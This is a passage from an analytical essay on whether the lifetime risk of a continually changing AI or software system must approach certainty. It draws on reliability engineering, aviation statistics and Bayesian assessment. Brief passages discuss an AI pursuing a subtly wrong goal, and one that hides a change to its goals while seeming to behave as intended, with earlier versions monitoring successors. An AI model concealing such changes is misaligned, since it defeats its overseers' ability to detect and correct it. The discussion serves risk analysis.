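| 1% divided by n² | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The system in the middle row satisfies every premise of the certainty argument, yet it has an 81% chance of surviving a billion changes. Over any realistic planning period, it matters more that the risk per change falls at all than that the sum of those risks over endless changes is finite.

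### Flaws that all the changes share

The risks of successive changes are often connected, like the yearly risks in the earlier example of the possible defect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI's method of judging changes is flawed. If it is, each change has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, the changes are safe. The first change has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the total risk never rises above 10%, because a catastrophe can happen only if the method is flawed.

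Each safe change is evidence that the method lacks the flaw. The chance that it has the flaw falls from 10% to 6.2% after ten safe changes, and to 0.07% after 100. The risk from each new change, given survival so far, falls fast enough that the sum of these risks stays finite over endless changes, even though nobody has repaired the method. So a risk present at the first change need not recur at full strength at every later one.

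It works well only for flaws that would soon cause a catastrophe. If the flawed method caused one only once in a million changes, a hundred safe changes would barely lower the 10%. The changes must also test the same thing. Yampolskiy's view that developers may succeed with several generations of models and still fail later makes sense if the decisive flaw appears only in systems more capable than any before them. And if a change alters the method of judging changes, there is a new risk that the method is flawed. If that risk keeps recurring with the same odds each time, the total again grows without limit.

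Christiano objects to the figure of a billion changes because the failures of related changes tend to occur together. Ordinary software updates consist of many small features, he notes, and dividing a change into many parts does not make its failure overwhelmingly likely. This argument is persuasive for the parts of one update, but less so for updates made centuries apart by very different systems.

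### Whether later generations would repair earlier mistakes

Another critic said that Yudkowsky's argument treats a bug as permanent. If the first designers leave a problem unsolved, the fourth or tenth generation of the system may solve it. A half-finished AI could learn more about its intended purpose and fix itself as it became more capable. The chance of failure would then not build up over a billion changes, because the source of the risk would be gone.

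The reply in that discussion was that some bugs affect the process that is supposed to find bugs. If an AI has a fault that makes it label faulty code as correct, there is no reason to expect it to find that fault, and it may add others. A second reply was that an AI that pursues its goals badly has a reason to get better at pursuing them, so it may correct errors of that sort. But if its goal is slightly wrong, improvement makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. It may learn exactly what its designers intended without this changing what it wants, just as it may learn the mass of the Moon.

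These replies show only that repair can fail. Christiano thinks a bug is dangerous only if it changes what the program is trying to achieve while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and the resulting AI then hides the change. He expects such bugs to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions of the system can also monitor their successors, and he thinks an unexpected situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervising systems at once.

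If operators or later generations reverse 99% of unsafe changes in time, the hazard falls to a hundredth of what it was. This could prevent disaster over a century, but a hundredth of an infinite sum is still infinite, so the certainty argument still holds if change is endless. The argument fails if the repairs also improve how the system makes and checks changes, so that unsafe changes become rarer, or a smaller share escapes repair, fast enough for the total hazard to be finite.

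### The martingale reply

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, offered a different answer to Yudkowsky in the 2013 discussion. He argued that a system can face a substantial risk at every step and still have a good chance of lasting forever if each possible step towards failure is balanced by a possible step away from it. His model was the martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Benja Fallenstein illustrated this with a civilisation that tries to survive forever and loses everything if its share of the universe's resources falls to zero.

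For an AI, replace the share of resources with a measure of quality, X, that lies between 0 and 1. Catastrophe happens when X reaches 0, and X then stays there. Write X₀ for the present quality and Xₙ for the quality after n changes. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected quality after the next change is at least as high as the quality now:

E[Xₙ₊₁ | history] ≥ Xₙ.

Applying this from one change to the next gives E[Xₙ] ≥ X₀ for every n. Since Xₙ is 0 if a catastrophe has happened and at most 1 if it has not, its expected value cannot exceed the probability that no catastrophe has happened. Therefore

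P(no catastrophe in n changes) ≥ E[Xₙ] ≥ X₀.

This bound is the same for every n, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is also at least X₀. A system that starts at 0.9 and satisfies the condition has a lifetime risk of at most 10%, however many times it changes.

An example shows how the condition limits the risk. Let a system start at a quality of 0.5. The first change raises this to 0.75 with probability 2/3 and otherwise destroys the system, so the expected quality is still 0.5. The next change halves the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.875, with probability 6/7. The one after that succeeds with probability 14/15, and so on. Every change could end in catastrophe, but the chance of surviving them all is

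2/3 × 6/7 × 14/15 × … = 1/2,

which is exactly the starting quality. The hazards are 1/3, 1/7, 1/15 and so on, and they have a finite sum. They must fall because each risk has to buy an improvement, and the closer quality comes to its maximum of 1, the less improvement is left to buy.

Fallenstein thought this sounds mostly like a restatement of the problem, and in an exact sense that is right. For any system, let X be the probability, given everything that has happened so far, that it never has a catastrophe. The expected value of X after the next change always equals its current value, so X is a quality measure that meets the condition for every system with a positive chance of never having a catastrophe. Finding a quality measure with a high starting value is the same task as showing that the lifetime risk is low.

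Steinhardt agreed that martingales might be only a rephrasing, but thought the rephrasing useful because it suggests a decision rule. A system could combine the danger to humanity and its own ignorance into one score, and act only when the expected score does not rise. It could then take a risk now if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. The rule works only if the system's probabilities are accurate, since a system that underestimates the risk of each change will calculate a steady score while the real danger grows.

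Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees behind such a score would come from. He said testing could supply them only if every new case were an independent draw from the same distribution as the tested cases, because otherwise each change of context would break the guarantee. Another participant answered that not all statistical tests need that assumption. But they still need some assumption that connects past cases to future ones, and a system that keeps changing itself and its surroundings can make any such assumption false. Neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein proposed a quality measure for an actual AI, and Fallenstein noted that the condition "doesn't tell us how to make that happen".

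## What fault removal does to the failure rate

Reliability engineers can estimate the number of faults left in a real system and use it as a measure of quality. Software is the clearest case because it does not wear out. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) describes software as pure design, so all its failures come from design mistakes. Correcting a mistake ends the failures it caused, and the failure rate can keep falling as long as engineers find faults faster than they add them.

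### Failure-rate targets

Engineers usually start from a mission time, which is how long a system has to work, and a risk they will accept over that time. If that risk is small, dividing it by the mission time gives roughly the highest constant failure rate they can allow.

Regulators require that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems not be expected "over the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers usually take this to mean a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The figure is partly arbitrary. Regulators wanted system failures to cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause such an accident, and gave each kind an equal share of the risk.

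A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. A kind of failure at the limit has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. If all 100 kinds were at the limit, the fleet would lose about nine aircraft. Current US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still has manufacturers calculate an average probability per flight hour.

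IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protection system that has to act at most once a year, each level limits the probability that the system fails when it is needed. A manual from the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives this limit as one in 10 at level 1 and one in 10,000 at level 4. For systems that act more often, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures. That limit is one per 100,000 hours at level 1 and becomes ten times stricter with each level.

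None of these targets requires the failure rate to fall. A function that fails once in a billion hours has a 50% chance of failing within 79,000 years of continuous use, and it will certainly fail eventually. That rate is acceptable for an aircraft that will be in service for only a few decades.

Even the finite target is hard to reach. Littlewood and Strigini cite a tentative analysis of US records that put the failure rate of some avionics software at between one in 10 million and one in 100 million per hour. These rates are 10 to 100 times the target for catastrophic failures, although not all of the failures counted were catastrophic.

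### Models of reliability growth

Reliability growth models describe how the failure rate falls as engineers find and remove faults. They use m(t), the expected number of failures by time t. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) separates models in which m(t) approaches a limit from those in which it grows without bound. Many reliability growth models treat failures as a Poisson process, so the chance of no failure by time t is exp(−m(t)). In those models, m(t) is the cumulative hazard of the first failure, so Lyu's distinction is the same as the summability test.

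The oldest of the three best-known models comes from James Duane, an engineer at General Electric. In the 1960s, he noticed that cumulative failures plotted against operating time often follow a straight line on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow, at a US Army agency called AMSAA, later turned this into a statistical model:

m(t) = λt^β, with failure rate λβt^(β − 1).

The failure rate falls if β is below 1. But the expected number of failures, m(t), grows without limit for every positive β, as the Weibull cumulative hazard does. If β is 0.5, m(t) doubles each time the operating time quadruples.

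John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto assumed that early repairs help most because engineers find the most active faults first. In their model,

m(t) = c ln(1 + dt), with failure rate cd/(1 + dt).

The expected number of failures also grows without limit, but much more slowly than a power of t. The failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow to keep the total finite.

Amrit Goel and Okumoto assumed a limited stock of faults, a on average, each of which shows itself at a rate b:

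m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)), with failure rate ab exp(−bt).

Here m(t) approaches a but never exceeds it, so the probability that the software never fails is exp(−a). This is also the probability that it had no faults to begin with, because in this model the number of faults is random and every fault eventually causes a failure. An earlier model, by Jelinski and Moranda, has a fixed number of faults, so failure is certain if there is at least one.

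To compare the models, suppose each predicts ten failures in the first year. Suppose also that one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic and engineers can learn from the rest. The cumulative hazard H of catastrophe is then m(t)/1,000.

| Model | Risk within 100 years | Risk within 1,000 years | Risk within 1 million years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, ten failures every year | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 100% |
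| Duane and Crow, β = 0.5 | 9.5% | 27% | practically 100% | 100% |
| Musa–Okumoto, d = 1 per year | 6.4% | 9.5% | 18% | 100% |
| Goel–Okumoto, half the faults found in the first year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A failure record may not show which row applies. In one of Lyu's examples, testers found 16 failures in the first 32 hours, 23 by hour 64 and 24 by hour 72. Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto curves fitted to the first two points give almost the same total for hour 72, 24.0 and 24.3 failures. But the Goel–Okumoto curve levels off at 28 failures, while the Musa–Okumoto curve reaches 57 after 1,000 hours and keeps rising without limit.

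Formal estimation methods have the same problem. Lyu reports that estimates of the total number of failures in exponential models, such as Goel–Okumoto, are sometimes barely above the number already seen and sometimes infinite. Different models also give quite different predictions from the same data. Lyu shows that the exponential curve is a first approximation to any model with a finite number of faults. The curve often fits well, but a good fit is therefore weak evidence about how the remaining faults behave, and it cannot show that their number is finite.

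### A worst-case rate for N faults

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of the British safety consultancy Adelard put an upper limit on the failure rate without fitting a curve. Their argument needs only an estimate of N, the number of faults at release.

Take a fault that causes failures at a rate λ, and suppose engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The probability that it is still there after time t is exp(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

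λ exp(−λt).

A very active fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly removed it. A very inactive fault also contributes little because it rarely causes a failure. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives exp(−λt)(1 − λt) = 0, so the worst rate is λ = 1/t. The contribution is then 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. Adding up N faults gives

expected failure rate at time t ≤ N/(et).

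For example, ten faults and 10,000 hours of use give a maximum failure rate of about one per 2,700 hours. With a single fault, meeting a target of one failure per billion hours could take up to 370 million hours of use. One copy would need 42,000 years to accumulate those hours, while 10,000 copies would need about four years if they were used in the same ways and engineers corrected all of them together.

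This limit falls in proportion to 1/t, which has an infinite sum, but N faults still cause at most N failures in total. No fault can be at the worst rate at every moment, because that rate, 1/t, keeps changing while the fault's λ stays fixed. The area under λ exp(−λt) over infinite time is exactly 1 for any positive λ, which corresponds to the fault causing one failure before engineers remove it.

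*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends the theory to software that probably has no faults. If the expected number of faults, N, is below 1, the probability that the software has none is at least 1 − N, so its chance of never failing is also at least 1 − N. Suppose N was 0.1 before a period of testing. In the worst case, the software has a 97.5% chance of running without failure for another period of the same length and a 90.5% chance for 100 such periods, and the chance never falls below 90% however long it runs. If the software had exactly one fault before testing, the corresponding figures are 75%, 5% and zero.

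The method assumes that people keep using the software in the same ways, that removing one fault does not affect the others, and that engineers correct each fault after its first failure. If engineers correct each fault only after it has caused d failures, the limit rises to Nd/(et). If there were infinitely many faults, each infinitely small, removing some of them would not reduce the failure rate.

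Where the assumptions hold, the worst-case limit seems to be reasonably close to the actual failure rate. In an experiment with three programs that contained 31 distinct faults in total, most times to failure were longer than the minimum that Bishop and Bloomfield's formula predicted. They calculate that if the faults' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times the actual failure rate.

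### New faults in new releases

Developers who keep changing a system keep introducing new faults. Even a repair can introduce one. Lyu describes a model by Littlewood and Verrall in which each attempted fix produces a new program that may be better or worse than the old one.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that one bad fix or upgrade makes little difference in the long run. If a change at time t₁ introduces a fault, that fault later adds at most 1/(e(t − t₁)) to the failure rate, which is almost the same as 1/(et) once t is much larger than t₁. But the limit on the failure rate stops falling if the upgrades never end. If a developer releases a new version every three months, for example, the newest faults are never more than three months old.

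Once engineers remove faults as fast as new releases add them, the number of first failures per year equals the number of new faults per year that nobody finds before they cause a failure. Fixing a fault sooner after its first failure prevents repeats but cannot push the failure rate below that level.

For catastrophes, let cₙ be the expected number of catastrophic faults that release n introduces and that nobody removes before they act. A catastrophe requires at least one such fault, and the probability of having at least one cannot exceed the expected number. Therefore

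lifetime risk ≤ c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

This holds whether or not the releases are independent. If the sum is below a stated ceiling, so is the lifetime risk. A finite sum greater than 1 gives no useful limit by itself. But if the faults in different releases are independent and no release is certain to contain a fatal one, the summability theorem shows that the lifetime risk is still below 1.

Suppose a developer releases a version every quarter, each version introduces ten faults on average, and one fault in 1,000 is catastrophic. If engineers remove 90% of the catastrophic faults before the faults act, every cₙ is 10 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.001. Over a century, the 400 releases introduce an average of 0.4 catastrophic faults that engineers don't remove in time. If faults arise independently, the risk of catastrophe is 33% over that century and 98% over 1,000 years, and catastrophe is certain if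 the releases never end.

If each release instead introduces 1% fewer catastrophic faults than the one before, the sum over all releases is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, so the lifetime risk is at most 10%. At that rate, the number of such faults per release halves about every 17 years. If the number fell only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the release number, the sum would be infinite.

A finite sum is sufficient to keep the total risk bounded, but not necessary. In the earlier example of a 10% chance that the method of judging changes is flawed, the expected number of fatal faults over endless changes is infinite, but the lifetime risk is 10%.

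What determines the number of faults per release? Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treat development as a series of barriers. Each stage of the work creates faults, and each later review or test catches a share of them. If coding creates R faults per thousand lines and three barriers catch shares D₁, D₂ and D₃, the number that remains is

R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × (1 − D₃).

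Bloomfield and Guerra estimated the share of faults that each barrier caught in a small safety-critical project of about 1,500 lines. Code and design reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults that reached them, testing 37–48%, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, 60–77%. These are upper limits because nobody can count the faults that every barrier missed. If the three barriers catch 30%, 45% and 70%, about 12% of coding faults get through all three.

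The same barriers let through the same share of faults each time. If developers write the same amount of new code with the same care, every release adds the same number of faults, as in the example that ended in certain catastrophe. To make the number fall, they have to change less code, make fewer mistakes or keep improving the barriers. Customers may not let them change less. In this project, the client revised the requirements so much that the developers modified about 70% of the code for the second version. Another safety-critical system that Bloomfield and Guerra studied went through 21 versions in about four years.

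Retraining an AI model can be an even larger change, because it can alter any part of the model's behaviour. Removing one fault may not leave the others as they were, since training that stops one kind of bad behaviour may make another more or less likely. The number of faults developers have fixed is therefore a poor guide to how many remain.

### Learning without catastrophes

Growth models assume that failures reveal faults, which engineers then fix. If the failure is an irreversible catastrophe, the fix comes too late, so engineers have to find the fault beforehand, either by inspection or through a precursor, a recoverable event caused by the same fault.

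Suppose a fault acts repeatedly until somebody removes it. Each time, it causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise a precursor. Engineers notice each precursor with probability r, and they remove the fault when they notice one. The chance that the fault ends in catastrophe is

q/(q + (1 − q)r).

If q is one in 1,000 and engineers notice every precursor, this chance is 0.1%. It is 0.2% if they notice half of them and 9% if they notice one in 100. Even poor detection therefore helps a great deal when a fault produces many precursors. How engineers can detect them is a separate problem.

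Fixing faults after warnings does not help with a fault that gives no warning. If q is 1, the fault's first event is the catastrophe, however attentive the engineers are. Many fixes to ordinary failures may leave such faults untouched, so the ordinary failure rate can fall quickly while the hazard of catastrophe stays the same. This problem does not appear in the table of growth models because the table is based on a constant share of catastrophic failures, one in 1,000. A developer who relies on a falling incident rate needs a reason to believe that the hazard of catastrophe is falling with it.

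### The airline record

Commercial aviation has one of the longest records of falling risk in a technology that keeps changing. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured the chance of death per passenger boarding, including deaths from deliberate attacks. According to MIT News' *Study*, that chance fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Barnett says the risk keeps falling, by about 7% a year, although people might have expected it to reach some "irreducible risk level".

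Over the same period, airline departures rose from 9.4 million in 1970 to 39.2 million in 2019, and passenger numbers rose from 310 million to 4.56 billion, according to international civil aviation statistics in IndexMundi's *World*. Multiplying these passenger numbers by the risk per boarding gives a rough estimate of deaths per year.

| Period | Boardings per death | Passengers in a representative year | Estimated deaths per year |
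|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 402 million (1973) | 1,150 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 654 million (1982) | 870 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.15 billion (1992) | 880 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 1.63 billion (2002) | 600 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 3.05 billion (2013) | 390 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 4.56 billion (2019) | 330 |

The last row uses traffic from before the pandemic. The risk per boarding fell 39-fold, but the estimated number of deaths per year fell only about 3.5-fold because people flew more. Between the second and third periods, safety per boarding improved by more than 70%, but the estimated number of deaths per year did not fall.

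Recent figures are less encouraging, though they are hard to interpret because accidents are now so rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16. At that pace, the rate halves about every 13 years. There were 394 deaths on board in 2025, and ATAG's *Facts & figures* counts 5 billion passengers that year, or about one death per 12.7 million passengers. That is no better than Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–22. But a single Air India crash caused 241 of the deaths, so one year is weak evidence about the trend.

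The record is good evidence that a technology's risk per use can fall while the technology keeps changing. Airlines adopted new aircraft, engines and flight-control software throughout these decades. MIT News attributes the improvement to technology such as collision avoidance systems, to extensive training and to the work of safety agencies. These advances do not spread automatically. In 2018–22, the risk per boarding in the group of countries with the worst records was 36.5 times that in the group with the best.

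Aviation could learn from thousands of deaths and continue flying, an opportunity that a system facing irreversible catastrophe would not have. Even aviation does not always use this opportunity. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023.

A finite total of accidents can also be far from an acceptable risk. In the five years to 2024, an average of 3.6 accidents a year killed passengers, according to Paul Hayes of the aviation data company Cirium, who says the number has halved every ten years for three decades. If it kept halving at that pace forever, there would be about 52 more such accidents. If a single one were enough to end aviation for good, the chance of avoiding it for even one year would be under 3%.

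## What a record without failures can prove

Years of operation without a catastrophe are evidence that a system is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on what the operator had reason to believe beforehand and on whether the same system is still running. The mathematics is simplest for a system that never changes.

### Laplace's rule

Suppose a system goes through independent trials, such as flights, days of operation or user requests, and has the same unknown probability x of failing each one. An observer with no idea what x is might start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call a starting belief like this a prior, and this one a uniform prior.

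A system survives n trials with probability (1 − x)^n, so a safe record makes low values of x more plausible and high values less so. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, weights each value of x by this probability. The chance that the next trial fails is the weighted average of x:

∫ x(1 − x)^n dx ÷ ∫ (1 − x)^n dx = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 98 safe trials, the risk on the next one is 1%.

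The rule gives hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the earlier example of hazards that fall too slowly for their sum to be finite. After n safe trials, the chance of getting through m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of surviving another n trials is therefore about one half, however large n is, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a safety-critical program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor has no other evidence, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). For even odds that the program will run for a billion hours without failing, the assessor must first watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to about 11 years if nobody changed the software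 during that time.

Stronger prior beliefs help, but then most of the final confidence comes from them. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours. The assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the need for very long tests. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. The total running time before each estimate grew faster, from 22 to 70 times the estimated mean. Later repairs help less, as the Musa–Okumoto model assumes. Littlewood and Strigini think better statistics can't help, because there is too little evidence. One alternative they discuss is to design the surrounding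 system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

### A falling estimate and a falling hazard

Under Laplace's rule, as in the earlier example of the possible defect, the estimated hazard falls while the actual hazard stays constant. If 1,000 systems have fixed failure probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 100 will get through nine trials without failing, and their average failure probability will be 1/11. About ten will get through 99 trials, with an average of 1/101. The average falls only because the more dangerous systems tend to fail first.

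An operator can't tell from one system's safe record whether engineers made the system safer or its hazard was low all along. Suppose engineers reduce a system's hazard from 1/2 on the first trial to 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. Its chance of surviving any number of trials is the same as that of a system with a constant hazard drawn from a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The two cases differ when the operator builds a new system from scratch, because better engineering carries over to it but the old system's safe record does not.

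If the hazard is constant, the chance of surviving forever is the probability that the hazard is exactly zero. Under the uniform prior, that probability is zero.

### Allowing for a system without faults

Software can have a failure probability of exactly zero because it does not wear out. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) argue that assessors should directly estimate the probability that a program is fault-free. They count a defect as a fault only if it would break a safety requirement in the system's intended use, so a program that sometimes displays the wrong colour can still be fault-free.

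If a system has probability p of being fault-free, its chance of surviving any period, however long, is at least p. Suppose p is 0.5 and the assessor has a uniform prior for the failure probability of a system that does have faults. A fault-free system is certain to pass n trials, and a faulty one passes them with an average probability of 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' theorem, the chance of fault-freeness after n safe trials is

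0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 99 safe trials, the chance that the system never fails is 100/101, or about 99%. Under Laplace's rule, it was zero after the same record.

The hazard now also falls fast enough for its sum to stay finite. After n safe trials, the system has faults with probability 1/(n + 2), and if it does, it fails the next trial with probability 1/(n + 2). The hazard is the product, 1/(n + 2)². From the first trial on, the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the same series as in the earlier section. The chance of never failing is 1/2, which is the prior probability that the system has no faults.

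Ninety-nine trials without a failure are such strong evidence only because, under the uniform prior, a faulty system fails half its trials on average. Strigini and Povyakalo call this prior's apparent caution deceptive. As with the flawed method of judging changes, a clean record is weak evidence about faults that rarely cause failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as a 50% chance that the system has no faults. The assessor then uses the worst prediction from any prior that fits those beliefs.

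For fault-freeness, Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior has a simple form. The system is fault-free with probability p and otherwise has one particular failure probability, q. After n safe trials, the chance of surviving m more is

(p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n + m)) ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n).

A few safe trials rule out the fault if q is near 1, and the fault hardly matters during the next m trials if q is near 0. The worst value lies in between, where failures are rare enough for the tests to have missed them but common enough to appear soon. So no prior is cautious for every purpose. For example, if we assume that faulty systems always fail, which sounds pessimistic, a single safe trial proves that the system has no fault.

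The table gives the chance of further survival after 100 safe trials.

| Prior belief | Next 10 trials | Next 100 trials | Next 1,000 trials | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no chance of fault-freeness | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% fault-free, otherwise uniform | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 50% fault-free, otherwise the worst case | 97% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% fault-free, otherwise the worst case | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

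In the last two rows, the record greatly raises the guaranteed chance of getting through another period of the same length without failure, but it does not raise the guaranteed chance of never failing. That chance equals the prior probability that the system has no faults, whether it has passed 100 trials or 100 billion.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for a high prior probability that software is fault-free. An organisation may have used the same process to build many similar products that turned out to be fault-free, or its verification steps may be known to catch a large share of faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose asking aircraft certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of the defects those requirements address.

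Both sources have the same weakness, because nobody can observe that a past product is fault-free, only that it has not failed yet. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore also allow for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure probability that is tiny but not zero. This works well for finite periods, but over an endless one it is a hazard floor. Proof could in principle support a claim that the failure probability is exactly zero, within the limits described earlier. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any.

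### Correlated tests and tests with failures

These calculations treat trials as independent, but failures often cluster, for instance when an aircraft flies through a storm or a vehicle drives on an unfamiliar kind of road. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) applied conservative inference to the case of an assessor who suspects that a failure changes the chance of another on the next trial. They found that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, further tests without failures eventually reduce confidence in the system.

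For example, one system might have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each trial, while another fails in 1% of trials overall, but only under one type of condition that lasts a very long time. If the tests all take place in a single stretch of unchanging conditions, the second system has a 99% chance of passing 100,000 in a row, while the first has only a 0.005% chance. A very long clean record is therefore evidence that the system being tested is the more dangerous one. Salako and Zhao also found that a few failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than none would, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

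A chance that the system has no faults limits this effect. A fault-free system passes every test whatever the correlation, and no faulty system can do better. So if the prior probability that the system is fault-free is 70%, it stays at or above 70% as long as no test fails.

A single failure resets a failure-free record to zero. If the failure is an irreversible catastrophe, the record ends there, but after a smaller failure an assessor has to decide what can still be claimed. Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared the uniform prior with conservative inference in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. To claim a 99% chance that a program handles its next 46 demands correctly, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without failure. The conservative assessor accepts only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure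 rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 demands without failure. If the program fails on one demand, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

After a system fails, some claims about its future can never be proved, however long it then runs safely. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the guaranteed chance of a future period without failures could never rise above 90.5%, and in another, with weaker prior evidence about low failure rates, the limit was 0.0045%. After any failure, the guaranteed chance that the system will never fail again is zero.

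Fixing the fault creates a new program. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Bev Littlewood and David Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the old record and start testing again.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Under the safety standard IEC 61508, a safe record is worth almost nothing after somebody changes the system. Developers may argue that a system is "proven in use" only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, consider this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still some evidence of safety, though it is hard to work out how much.

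Regulators elsewhere accept looser comparisons. US rules for simplified approval require a new medical device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French law requires a changed railway to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such a comparison can prove. In their model, an assessor has evidence about an old system and confidence c that the new one is no worse.

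In the table, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Each entry is the worst-case expected number of failures per million demands after the new system has passed a series of tests.

| Chance that the old system is fault-free | After 10 safe tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor makes no such claim | 5,130 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
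| 50% | 4,700 | 360 | 37 |
| 95% | 4,200 | 61 | 6.1 |

In the first row, the estimate can never fall below 1,000 per million, the limit that the assessor claimed for the old system. This holds even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, because the new system might be exactly as bad as the old one. The estimate can fall below that limit if there is some chance that the old system is fault-free. If the old system is fault-free with probability θ and the new one is no worse with probability c, both are fault-free with probability at least c + θ − 1. Before any tests of the new system, that probability is at least 40% in the second row and 85% in the third.

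Suppose an assessor is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one, and so uses the old system's estimated failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic, although it seems cautious. In one of their examples, the worst-case estimate after 100,000 safe tests is 26 failures per million demands, but this shortcut gives about nine. An old system that failed often would soon have failed a test, whereas an improved version might fail just rarely enough to pass and still be dangerous. For the same reason, a partial repair that makes a fault rarer also makes it harder to find.

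A system can stay the same while its surroundings change. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's navigation platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new conditions would be no harder on it. *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, a doctoral thesis by Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), studies the loss of evidence after changes. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines the old record with a prior probability that the system is free of faults, which helps most when the new version has little record of its own.

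### Widening use as evidence grows

An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. By the worst-case calculation, such a short record adds almost nothing to the prior confidence that the type will get through its lifetime without a failure. Rushby and colleagues argue that certification works anyway because it doesn't have to cover the whole lifetime at once. At first, a few aircraft fly for perhaps six months. If nothing goes wrong, the longer record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. This process is called confidence bootstrapping.

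With a 90% prior chance that the system is fault-free and 1,000 safe test flights, the worst-case risk over the next 100 flights is 0.4%. If each later stage is also a tenth as long as the record so far, the same limit applies at every stage. The fleet reaches 100 million flights after about 120 stages. Compounding the 0.4% over all these stages would give a total risk of 36%, but the true limit is 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the system is fault-free. As with Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, the stages can't all be worst cases, because the software has only one failure rate.

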